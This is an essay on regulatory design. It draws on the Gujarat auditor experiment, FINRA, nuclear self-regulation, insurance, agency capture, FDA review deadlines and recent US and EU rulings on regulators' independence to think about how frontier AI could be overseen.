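An outside auditor may need the goodwill of the company it checks to be hired again. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested how much this matters in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants that could cause serious pollution to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. Everyone involved thought the reports were unreliable, despite strong formal safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row and could lose their certification for false reports. But plants paid an average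 of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common type in the study. Many auditors evidently skipped some of the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers assigned about half of them at random to a new system and left the others under the old one:

| | Old system | New system |
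|---|---|---|
| **Who chose the auditor?** | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| **Who paid?** | The plant, at a price it negotiated | A central fund, at a fixed 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| **Who checked the readings?** | Hardly anyone | Independent engineers, who repeated a random 20% of them |
| **Did accuracy affect pay?** | No | Yes, in the second year |

In the second year, the more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees for each audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee stayed the same.

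Near the end of the experiment, engineers also made surprise visits to plants under the old system. These plants' auditors had reported that only 7% exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant complied.

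The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants under the new one. This suggests that the improvement came from incentives changing auditors' behaviour, not merely from using more honest firms.

Average emissions from plants under the new system also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions among those that had polluted most. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's habit of saving its harshest penalties for extreme violations. In the year before the experiment, about a tenth of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once as a punishment. Honest reports might have achieved little if the regulator had been unwilling to act on them.

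Rechecking a small share of readings can deter a lot of cheating. If an auditor falsifies one reading at each of ten plants, and each reading has an independent 20% chance of a recheck, the chance that the engineers will recheck at least one of the false readings is

*1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89*

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. They argue that each supports the others. An auditor who was paid more but not checked could still accept bribes. If auditors were checked but not randomly assigned, a reputation for leniency would still attract customers. Some false reporting continued even with all the changes in place. Auditors placed 39% of their particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the engineers' measurements.

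Pollution is also unusually easy to recheck, because a second engineer can take another sample a few days later with the same equipment. It is harder to pay auditors for accuracy when they assess a company's safety culture or an AI model's behaviour, because two honest auditors may reach different conclusions.

Credit ratings involve the same conflict of interest. A company that issues bonds usually pays the agency that rates them, and before the 2008 financial crisis agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Congress increased supervision of rating agencies after the crisis but left most issuers free to choose and pay them. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues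 knew of no reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives.

### How FINRA regulates brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates American brokers, the firms that buy and sell securities for customers. It is a private, non-profit organisation, but firms that deal with the public generally have to join, and it has more than 3,000 members. FINRA writes rules of conduct, inspects members, investigates complaints and can fine, suspend or expel members that break its rules. Congress has approved similar bodies for futures trading, the reliability of the electricity grid and horse racing.

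FINRA's members fund it through compulsory fees. This is closer to Gujarat's central fund than to the old system there, because a broker cannot respond to a harsh inspection by hiring a more lenient inspector. The industry as a whole could still weaken the rules if it controlled the board, but Thomas reports that the board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Public governors are barred from having a material business relationship with a member firm. They can outvote the industry governors, though they may know less about the industry and rely on what those governors tell them.

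The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government agency that regulates American financial markets, supervises FINRA. To change a rule, FINRA sends a proposal to the SEC, which usually publishes it for comment and then decides whether to approve it. Some minor changes take effect at once, but the SEC can suspend them. The SEC can also add to FINRA's rules or delete parts of them. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

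Private bodies also need supervision to make them write rules that their members don't want. Without it, Thomas warns, an SRO would do best to write one set of rules that satisfies the law and then stop. The SEC can impose its own rule if FINRA does nothing. The federal energy regulator has a weaker power over the body that sets standards for the electricity grid. It can order that body to propose a standard on a particular subject, but cannot impose consequences if the proposal is inadequate.

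FINRA has had serious failures. In 2009 a committee of its board found that staff had missed several chances to investigate the firm of Allen Stanford, who ran a fraud worth about $7 billion. This was partly because they were unsure whether the certificates he sold were securities, and so whether FINRA had authority over them. But SEC staff had suspected Stanford of fraud since 1997 and also failed to stop him for years, so the case is a poor argument for replacing FINRA with a government agency.

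### The constitutional limit on private rules

Americans have never settled how much government supervision a self-regulatory organisation needs. When Congress put stock exchanges under federal supervision in 1934, it left them largely to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early chairman of the SEC, said the government would "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". According to a history by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress required SEC approval or review for many more rules and disciplinary decisions. The exchanges and FINRA's predecessor kept most of the daily work, but the SEC increasingly controlled it.

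The US Constitution also requires supervision. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers and miners set working hours and wages for the rest of the industry. Four years later it upheld a coal law under which private boards proposed prices and a government commission made the final decision. Courts have drawn from these cases the private nondelegation doctrine, which allows a private body to help regulate if it remains subordinate to a public agency.

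Recent court cases have tested how much control the government must keep over a private regulator. In 2020, Congress created a private authority to regulate horse racing and told the Federal Trade Commission to approve its rules if they were consistent with the law. A federal appeals court ruled in 2022 that this left the commission with too little control, and Congress then gave the commission power to change the rules. Courts have disagreed about whether the authority's enforcement powers are lawful.

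FINRA faced a similar challenge when it tried to use a fast procedure to expel the broker Alpine Securities. In 2024 a federal appeals court held, in a preliminary ruling, that FINRA probably could not expel a member before the SEC had reviewed the case, but it let the rest of the proceeding continue. Expulsion matters more than a fine because a broker can hardly do business outside FINRA.

The Cato Institute argues that a private body with little supervision uses government power without being answerable for it, while a closely supervised one acquires the delays it was meant to avoid. This dilemma is real, but it is more serious for some of the body's work than for the rest. A private body could update a technical test every month without forcing anyone to do anything. A wrong decision to shut a company out of its market can do far more damage, but such decisions should be rare enough for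 a public agency to review each one before it takes effect.

### Nuclear operators and peer pressure

American nuclear operators regulate each other with much less legal authority. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the Three Mile Island accident, and every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States is a member. INPO cannot fine a member or close a reactor, but the government regulator, the NRC, can do both.

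INPO sends teams to inspect each plant roughly every two years. The teams include experienced staff from other companies, who know what a well-run control room looks like and take ideas back to their own plants. They grade the plant, and INPO discusses the results privately with the company's chief executive. At a yearly meeting, the chief executives of all the companies learn how their plants compare. The operators' mutual insurer takes INPO's grades into account when it sets premiums.

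The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows the strength and limits of peer pressure. INPO criticised its management for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO's president then told the owner's board that the plant was an embarrassment to the industry, and the company's two most senior executives soon left. INPO could offer a board criticism that other nuclear executives would support, but the company acted on it only after the government had closed its reactors.

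Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common measure of how well operators run a reactor, fell from about seven a year per American reactor in 1980 to around one by the mid-1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit. But the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience, so the trend alone doesn't show how much INPO contributed.

Peer pressure worked partly because operators believed that another serious accident at any plant could close them all, so a company with good reactors had a strong reason to care about a badly run plant hundreds of miles away. Most operators were also local monopolies when INPO began, so they could share safety information without helping a competitor. Only a few dozen companies were involved, they used similar equipment, and their executives met often enough to care about each other's opinion.

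Few other industries have all of these features. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the National Commission recommended that oil companies create a safety institute modelled on INPO, but warned that they compete more directly and guard their technology more closely than nuclear operators do. The thousands of brokers in FINRA have even less in common. One dishonest broker seldom threatens the survival of the others, so private disapproval would be a weak substitute for fines.

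Frontier AI companies resemble nuclear operators in some respects. There are few of them, and a disaster caused by one could lead governments to restrict them all. But they compete intensely, and sharing what they know about making a model safe may reveal how they built it. An AI equivalent of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the US nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, would probably need legal protection for sharing safety information, as well as a regulator that could act when peer pressure failed.

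### Who should test advanced AI?

By 2024 several governments had set up AI safety institutes to test advanced models, and they had to decide how much of the testing to do themselves. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) looked for guidance in nine existing systems of inspection and audit. Eight were American, including those for aircraft, medical software, company accounts, radio devices and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. The ninth was the EU's system for large online platforms.

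They divided every audit into developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it, and recorded who did each part. Public bodies did more of the work where an audit was "critical", which depended on four things:

- how uncertain the risk was
- how badly it could hurt outsiders
- how costly it was to verify a company's claims
- how sensitive the information was

Public bodies were also more involved in industries with only a few large firms. They were most involved in aircraft and nuclear cybersecurity, where government inspectors took part in every stage, and least involved in radio devices, where private laboratories did the testing and officials mainly checked the laboratories.

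Based on this pattern, Stein and colleagues advise governments to ask first how critical an audit is. If it is critical, a public body or an auditor appointed by one should do it. If not, the government should choose an auditor with the staff, skills and access to do it efficiently. For advanced AI, they recommend that public bodies take a direct part in tests for dangers such as help with biological weapons, especially "white-box" tests, which examine a model's internal workings. Private auditors under public oversight could review a company's management and much of its security, and run simpler "black-box" tests, which look only at a model's answers.

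Stein and colleagues estimate that a country with an AI industry the size of America's would need hundreds of public auditors. They scaled other regulators' staffing to the revenue of the American generative AI industry, then about $25 billion a year. This gave 600 to 900 staff based on aviation, 100 to 200 based on medical devices, and 1,250 to 2,000 based on nuclear cybersecurity, although the nuclear regulator had only about 40 people working on cybersecurity. The researchers call these rough first estimates, as the wide range shows. Revenue is also a poor guide to how many tests are needed, because an AI company can double its revenue without releasing any more models.

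A larger weakness of the recommendation, which the study acknowledges, is that it did not measure whether any of the nine systems worked. It assumed that a system works well when its auditors suit the industry's conditions. But governments may have chosen public inspectors for aviation for historical reasons, or chosen badly. Formal responsibility can also differ from practice. The study treats aviation as an example of heavy public involvement, yet Boeing ended up with 87% of the certification tasks for the 737 MAX.

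The case for public testing of the most dangerous abilities is still fairly strong, because it has support besides the comparison. A government can give its own staff access to classified information about weapons, and those staff don't depend on AI companies for business. The Gujarat experiment suggests that private auditors can also be reliable, but only if someone other than the company chooses them, pays them and checks a sample of their work. Some outside evaluators now work inside AI companies, which improves their access but does not by itself make them independent.

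### Insurers as regulators

Insurers have a different reason to check companies carefully, because they lose money when a customer causes harm. They can charge a careless company more, inspect its work, insist on precautions or refuse to cover it. Some also pay for safety research or lobby for stricter laws. But an insured company has less reason to be careful because someone else will pay, a problem known as moral hazard. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm overall only when the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect.

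Insurance could help with companies that, like the electric utility in Shavell's example, are too small to pay for the harm they might cause. Suppose an AI company with $10 billion in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing a $50 billion disaster, and a safety measure costing $200 million a year would halve that chance. On average, the measure would save society $250 million a year but save the company only $50 million, so the company will not pay for it.

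Now suppose an insurer covers the whole $50 billion. The measure reduces the insurer's expected payments by $250 million. If the insurer can verify that the company has adopted the measure, it can cut the premium by more than $200 million, and the company will go ahead. If the insurer cannot verify this, the premium stays the same and the company loses its financial reason to take even cheap precautions, so insurance would make the disaster more likely.

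The company would probably not buy such cover voluntarily, since a fair premium would be five times what it expects to lose without insurance. Trout therefore concludes that governments would need to make insurance compulsory. He favours a narrow requirement for a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialised mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through a "pure captive", an insurer that the developer owns and that covers no one else.

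A single specialised insurer could afford to employ AI experts and would not have to underprice the risk to win customers from competitors. In a mutual, each developer would help pay for the others' disasters, so it would have a reason to want them inspected. Nuclear operators already have a similar arrangement. But a mutual's owners might prefer low premiums and light inspections, particularly if they all believed a disaster was unlikely. Trout himself expects overconfidence to be common in a young industry with many start-ups.

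Insurers would also have to estimate the chance of a kind of disaster that has never happened. In the example, a fair premium would be $500 million a year if the chance is 1%. An insurer that put the chance at 0.1% would charge $50 million and could offer a discount of only $25 million for a measure that costs $200 million. Trout's critics point to insurers that underpriced risks to gain customers, or encouraged companies to tick boxes and hide information. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the research but has a commercial interest in the subject.

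Compulsory insurance could still be useful alongside a regulator. An insurer could base premiums partly on the results of government tests, much as the nuclear mutual uses INPO's grades, so it would have less need to devise its own measure of danger. But insurance would be a poor substitute for a regulator where a disaster could exceed any sum the insurer could pay, because neither the insurer nor the company would bear the losses beyond that point.

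## How can a regulator be independent and still accountable?

Private auditors, industry bodies and insurers work best under a public regulator that can overrule them. That regulator can fail too, so somebody has to check its work without taking over its decisions.

A regulator is independent when neither ministers nor the companies it regulates can dictate its decisions. Being free from one does not guarantee being free from the other. An agency that no minister controls may still depend on industry for money, data and its staff's next jobs, while an agency close to ministers is exposed to pressure from any company that can lobby them.

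Accountability is harder to define, because people use the word for almost anything good about government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens defines it narrowly as a relationship in which an official or agency must explain and justify its conduct to a particular person or body, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the official or agency may face consequences. The consequences can be informal. Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner, had to answer allegations of nepotism and corruption in court, but the publicity alone did great damage to her career. Ombudsmen and auditors often cannot punish anyone themselves, but they can expose a failure to a parliament that has the power to do so.

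By this definition, an agency that only publishes its data is not accountable, because no specific person or body can demand an answer from it. Public consultation is not accountability either, because it happens before the decision and involves no judgement or consequences.

The definition also suggests how independence and accountability can coexist. A minister who orders an inspector to drop a case controls the decision, whereas a parliamentary committee that asks about the case a year later holds the inspector to account without changing the decision. In practice, control and accountability are hard to separate, because officials who expect questions think about their answers in advance. If the person asking can dismiss them for any reason, they may treat a question as an order.

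### Why legislators give up control

Majone, who described Europe as a "regulatory state", argued that independent regulators make a government's promises credible. Politicians face elections every few years, and a policy they sincerely support today may become inconvenient before the next one. Companies will not spend much on complying with a rule if they expect ministers to relax it. Politicians can bind themselves by handing the rule to officials who do not need votes.

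Suppose a company can either spend £50 million on safety equipment or risk an £80 million fine. If the chance that the government will enforce the rule is *q*, the company saves money by complying only if

*80q > 50, so q > 0.625*

If the company thinks a minister is as likely to relent as to enforce, it expects to lose £40 million by waiting, so it does not buy the equipment. The minister must then either back down or fine a large employer just before an election, which makes backing down more likely. An independent official could raise *q* above 0.625 without changing the rule or the fine.

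The case for independence comes from economists' work on central banks, which also supply the best evidence for it. Alesina and Summers (1993) found that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no worse growth. Critics reply that voters who dislike inflation may choose both low inflation and an independent central bank. Safety regulators have no single figure like inflation to compare, so the case for their independence rests more on reasoning than on measurement.

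The democratic objection to independence is that decisions about risk are also decisions about values, and voters cannot remove the regulators who make them. The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), which ended most legal protection for the heads of American regulators, quotes an earlier ruling: "The diffusion of power carries with it a diffusion of accountability." The argument is that when one elected president is in charge, people know whom to blame and vote out.

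Majone accepted part of this objection. He thought independent agencies should pursue aims that can benefit everybody, while elected politicians should keep decisions that take from some people to give to others. Safety rules are hard to sort this way, because a stricter limit on a chemical may save lives near a factory but eliminate jobs inside it. Elections are also a poor way to judge a regulator, because a voter who dislikes how the government approves medicines has only one vote to express that and every other opinion. A reasonable compromise is for legislators to decide how much risk the public should bear, and for independent officials to apply that decision to individual companies. This requires legislators to make such decisions openly, but they can often avoid blame by passing vague laws instead.

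### What each overseer can detect

Several bodies can call a regulator to account, and each notices some failures better than others:

| Who checks | What they can detect | What they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Legislature** | Failures that voters or companies complain about | Slow harm that nobody has noticed |
| **Ministers** | Bad management and conflict with government policy | Problems that would embarrass the government |
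| **Courts** | Decisions that are unlawful, unfair or badly reasoned | Inaction, and poor judgement within the law |
| **Auditors** | Waste, missed inspections and ignored warnings | Whether the standard itself is right |
| **Readers of published reasons** | Conclusions that do not follow from the evidence | Evidence that the agency left out |
| **Members of the public who comment** | Facts and side effects unknown to officials | The interests of people who do not take part |

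The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz (1984) compared two ways for a legislature to watch an agency. It can send out "police patrols", which routinely look for trouble, or set up "fire alarms", which let other people report it. Legislators prefer fire alarms because they take less time and effort and win the gratitude of whoever complained. Fire alarms work well for an industry with lawyers in the capital, but badly for people who do not know they are in danger, such as employees in a building with high radon levels.

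Courts have a similar bias. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the US Supreme Court overturned a decision to drop a rule requiring automatic seat belts or airbags in new cars. The road safety agency had concluded that the seat belts would not work, but had never explained why it did not require airbags instead. The judges could find this gap only because the agency had to publish its reasons. But the challenge came from an insurer, which had the money to sue and a motive to do so because it paid for injuries. Two years later, in *Heckler v. Chaney*, the same court held that judges should normally not review an agency's decision to take no enforcement action. A company can therefore challenge overly strict enforcement much more easily than its neighbours can challenge a failure to enforce.

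Auditors can discover that a regulator failed to act, though often too late. After Bernard Madoff's investment fraud collapsed in December 2008, the inspector general of the Securities and Exchange Commission found that the agency had received six substantial complaints over sixteen years and had never checked whether Madoff's trades took place.

Public comments give a regulator evidence, and in the United States they can also help hold it accountable, because an agency that ignores an important comment may lose in court. However, participation is very uneven. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) found that American agencies tended to change their rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but found no similar effect for other groups. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner (2010) describes a further problem she calls "information capture", in which companies can send an agency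 so much technical material that only other companies can afford to read and answer it.

More accountability is not always better. Bovens proposes judging it by, roughly, whether it lets citizens' representatives control an agency (the democratic perspective), stops the agency from abusing its power (the constitutional perspective), and helps the agency improve (the learning perspective). A fierce public hearing may strengthen democratic control but teach officials mainly to avoid blame.

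### Regulatory capture and how to prove it

People often allege capture whenever a regulator makes a decision that an industry likes. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss argue that this is far too easy. They define capture as regulation that is repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the industry's, through the intent and action of the industry itself. To prove it, a critic must:

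1. set out what the public interest required, in a form that others can dispute
2. show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest
3. show that the industry sought this change, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused much of it

The third step is usually the hardest. The Minerals Management Service, the offshore oil regulator, favoured production before the Deepwater Horizon disaster, and oil companies lobbied it. But Carrigan's evidence shows that politicians and the public also wanted cheap oil and revenue, which could explain why the agency favoured production. The evidence on the Boeing 737 MAX is stronger, because Boeing planned to describe the MCAS software in a way that would reduce scrutiny. Yet the Federal Aviation Administration was also short of engineers, and an understaffed agency may approve the same aircraft without being captured.

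The remedy depends on why the agency is failing. If companies have captured it, a larger budget may pay for more of the same decisions, whereas an understaffed agency may need little more than money. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where the industry has reduced the benefits of regulation but not eliminated them. Most cases that people call capture are probably weak, if they are capture at all, and abolishing the regulator would leave the public worse off.

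### Fees and deadlines at the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) provides unusually detailed evidence on how money and deadlines shape a regulator's decisions. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies for reviewing new drugs. In return, the agency promised to decide on most applications by a deadline, eventually six months for priority drugs and ten for others. By 2008 these fees covered about half of the $680 million the FDA spent on the reviews.

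A company pays the fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, so the agency earns nothing extra by approving it. The FDA is under pressure to work quickly, though, because it could lose tens of millions of dollars for staff if it missed too many deadlines. Congress has to renew the arrangement every five years, and the FDA negotiates its targets with industry before each renewal.

These deadlines affected the timing of the FDA's decisions. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) studied the timing of 1,034 approvals from 1950 to 2008. Once the six-month deadline applied, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month the approval rate had fallen nearly twelvefold. There was no such peak before 1992. When Congress shortened the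 deadline for standard drugs from twelve months to ten, the peak moved to the tenth month, which is hard to explain unless the deadline caused it.

It is much less certain whether the rush harmed patients. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They reported that 14% of the first group later had severe safety problems, against 3% of the second. The FDA pointed out errors in the data. Carpenter admitted omitting four or five severe warnings, but said many were missing from the FDA's own records too. The corrected figures were 15% of the 88 drugs in the first group and 5% of the 226 in the second, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

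These percentages correspond to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance, but it depends on a few drugs being classified correctly. If five of the 13 belonged in the other group, the rates would be about 10% and 7%, and the difference could easily be chance.

The 2012 study repeated the comparison on 337 drugs, adjusting for each drug's novelty and the disease it treated. Drugs approved just before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new severe warning and 6.92 times the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the data still contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious differences between the drugs. After correcting the data and making more adjustments, they found that the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli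 was an FDA economist, so he had an interest in the result, but Carpenter and his co-authors also had a published finding to defend.

The difficulty of the drugs probably doesn't explain the whole result. Difficult drugs may both take longer to review and be more likely to cause trouble, but the comparison group included drugs that the FDA approved after the deadline, and many of those were presumably difficult too.

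Officials also seem to hurry without any formal deadline. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the end of each month and before major national holidays. Drugs approved in these periods had significantly more harmful effects, including deaths. The FDA's official deadlines did not drive this pattern, according to *FDA rush to meet drug approval deadlines doubles adverse patient effects* (Becker's Hospital Review). An FDA spokesperson said that almost 40% of approvals came in December during the 1980s and up to 1992, and that they have been more spread out since. Abolishing the official deadlines might therefore just bring back the December rush.

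Even if Carpenter and his colleagues are right about the harm, this is not a clear case of capture, because patients' groups wanted faster reviews as well as drug companies, and people die waiting for good drugs. Carpenter and his colleagues accept that the deadlines may do more good than harm, and add that safety problems after approval may have hurt the companies and patients who had asked for them. The case is better evidence that a regulator will protect whatever its funding depends on. A fee agreement that measured the quality of decisions as well as their speed would give officials a reason to take an extra month when they needed it.

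### Allegations of capture in AI policy

In 2024 Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues published *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, based on interviews with 17 experts on American AI policy. Fifteen of them thought that the industry influenced policy by setting the agenda. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information. The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that put too much weight on some goals.

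The study is a useful record of what well-placed people suspected when the United States had no dedicated AI regulator to capture, but it could not show that companies had changed a particular policy. Later work explains why capture is plausible. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that fast technical change, concentrated resources and the companies' superior knowledge all make it more likely. Officials who know they lack expertise ask for advice, and much of the expertise is inside the dominant companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that established professions threatened by AI, such as law and medicine, would also have reason to press a central regulator. Their pressure could distort policy just as badly, although it would not be capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense because these professions are not the regulated industry.

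The companies' political aims have also become easier to observe. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped launch a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose what they saw as excessive regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that favours stronger safeguards. This spending is good evidence of intent and shows that the industry is divided, but it does not show how far either side has changed the law. Public comments may help researchers assess that influence, because they can compare what a company asked for with what an agency did. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examines such comments as a source of evidence for regulators.

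### Trump v. Slaughter

For ninety years, American law protected the heads of many regulators from dismissal. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, has five commissioners with seven-year terms. Its statute lets the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld this protection in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), and Congress later created many similar commissions.

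In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He said their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, but did not accuse them of inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three and overruled what was left of *Humphrey's Executor*.

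Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who cannot answer for subordinates he cannot remove. Roberts thought the FTC clearly uses executive power, because it makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them on the government's behalf. He also denied that protecting commissioners from removal by the president frees them from politics, arguing that it often makes them more obedient to Congress.

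In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied that the Constitution does not mention removal and that Congress had been creating independent regulators since 1887. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reports that she expected "chaos" from the questions the majority left open. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but questioned whether Congress would have given these agencies power to make rules and judge cases had it known that a president would come to control them.

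The ruling covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, thinks the president can now probably fire the members of dozens of commissions at will. Trump had already fired a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in June 2025. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that he also fired Democratic members of agencies that protect people from workplace discrimination and unsafe products.

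### The Federal Reserve exception

On the same day, the court protected Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, by five votes to four. Only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were in both majorities. Trump had tried to fire Cook in August 2025 over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. The law allows the president to remove a governor only "for cause".

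The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026) let Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook stay in office while she challenges her removal in court. It held that courts can review the president's reasons for removing a governor, and that the governor must first see the evidence and have a chance to respond. Cause must meet a "substantial threshold", which depends on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's work. The court did not decide whether the allegations against Cook were true or serious enough to justify removing her.

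The court's explanation for treating the Federal Reserve differently partly matches Majone's. During the Revolutionary War, Congress printed so much money that the currency became almost worthless. It then restrained itself by creating a bank whose directors answered to private shareholders. The first two national banks had similar independence, and the court concluded that the Federal Reserve continues their tradition.

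A company's doubts about whether a president will enforce a safety rule are much like an investor's doubts about inflation, but the court's exception for the Federal Reserve depends on history as well as on that logic. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that other agencies may need a precedent from the founding era to claim the same protection, and a regulator of aircraft, nuclear reactors or software will have trouble finding one.

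### What still protects an American regulator

A president can now replace the people who run most agencies but cannot repeal the laws those agencies must follow. If the law sets only a general duty to protect the public, a new head is free to do much less. Congress can instead set specific duties, such as inspecting every plant once a year or refusing any drug without evidence that it works. Such duties matter more than before, because a court can check whether the agency has carried them out.

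Congress can also restrict how an agency acts. Besides rules on evidence and consultation, the Congressional Research Service mentions quorum and supermajority requirements. If a commission has three members from one party and two from the other, and needs four votes to act, at least one member of the smaller group must agree. But if the president fires those two and leaves their seats empty, the commission can't act. That keeps both dangerous and good products off the market if companies need the commission's permission to sell them, but if companies can sell until the commission stops them, they can keep selling dangerous products.

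Separate funding protects an agency from Congress more than from its own head. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 2024. In February 2025, Trump's new acting director told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter.

Most of a regulator's scientists and inspectors are civil servants, whom the government generally cannot dismiss for their political views. This protection is also less secure than it was. Trump ordered a new category of policy staff who would be easier to dismiss, and the Congressional Research Service notes that *Slaughter* may affect the older court decisions that protect civil service tenure. A duty to publish test results and inspection reports may be more durable. A political appointee can overrule a scientist, but if the law requires the regulator to publish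 the scientist's findings, outsiders will at least know about it.

Courts have become more willing to contradict agencies about the law. Under the 1984 *Chevron* precedent, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended this deference in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a case in which herring fishers challenged a rule that made them pay for government observers on their boats. Judges must now interpret statutes for themselves, though they can still give weight to an agency's experience, and Congress can still expressly leave a decision to an agency.

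*Loper Bright* makes it harder for a president to have an agency escape its duties by reinterpreting its statute. It also makes it harder for a cautious regulator to apply an old statute to a technology that Congress did not foresee. Congress would therefore have to define a new regulator's powers more precisely, which is difficult when the technology changes quickly.

The *Slaughter* opinion may leave room for one kind of protected body, an agency that only investigates and publishes, as the National Transportation Safety Board does after air crashes. The opinion contrasts the power to sue companies with powers of "an investigative and informative nature", which an earlier case treated as help for Congress. Such an agency could therefore argue that it does not use executive power. No court has yet settled this, and the agency would need another agency to act on its findings.

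### A European answer

The European Union has reached almost the opposite conclusion about the authorities that enforce its data protection law. Each member state must have at least one, and it must act with "complete independence". A government can dismiss an authority's members only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the job.

In *Commission v Germany* (2010), Germany raised the same democratic objection that later succeeded in *Slaughter*. It argued that its state governments had to supervise its data protection authorities so that officials remained answerable to voters. The EU's Court of Justice disagreed. It held that democracy did not require ministers to be able to direct an authority's decisions, because parliaments could choose its leaders, define its powers by law and require it to report to them, and courts could review its decisions. The two courts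 were interpreting different texts, but they also disagree about what makes a regulator accountable. The American court relies on the power to dismiss officials, while the European court accepts a combination of appointment, reporting and judicial review.

Hungary then tested whether a government could avoid the rule by reorganising its regulator. Its data protection commissioner, András Jóri, began a six-year term in September 2008, but in January 2012 Hungary replaced his office with a new authority under a different head. The Court of Justice ruled in April 2014 that a state may change the structure of its regulator but must let the existing head finish the term. Jóri's original term had less than six months left by then, so the ruling was mainly useful as a warning to other governments.

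Ministers can also use informal pressure to remove the head of a regulator where the law limits dismissal. In January 2025 British ministers wanted regulators to do more for economic growth, and decided that the Competition and Markets Authority needed a new chair. The chair, Marcus Bokkerink, agreed to step down, and the government replaced him on an interim basis with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business. Because Bokkerink left voluntarily, ministers never had to prove that they had grounds to dismiss him.

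## Who regulates frontier AI now, and with what powers?

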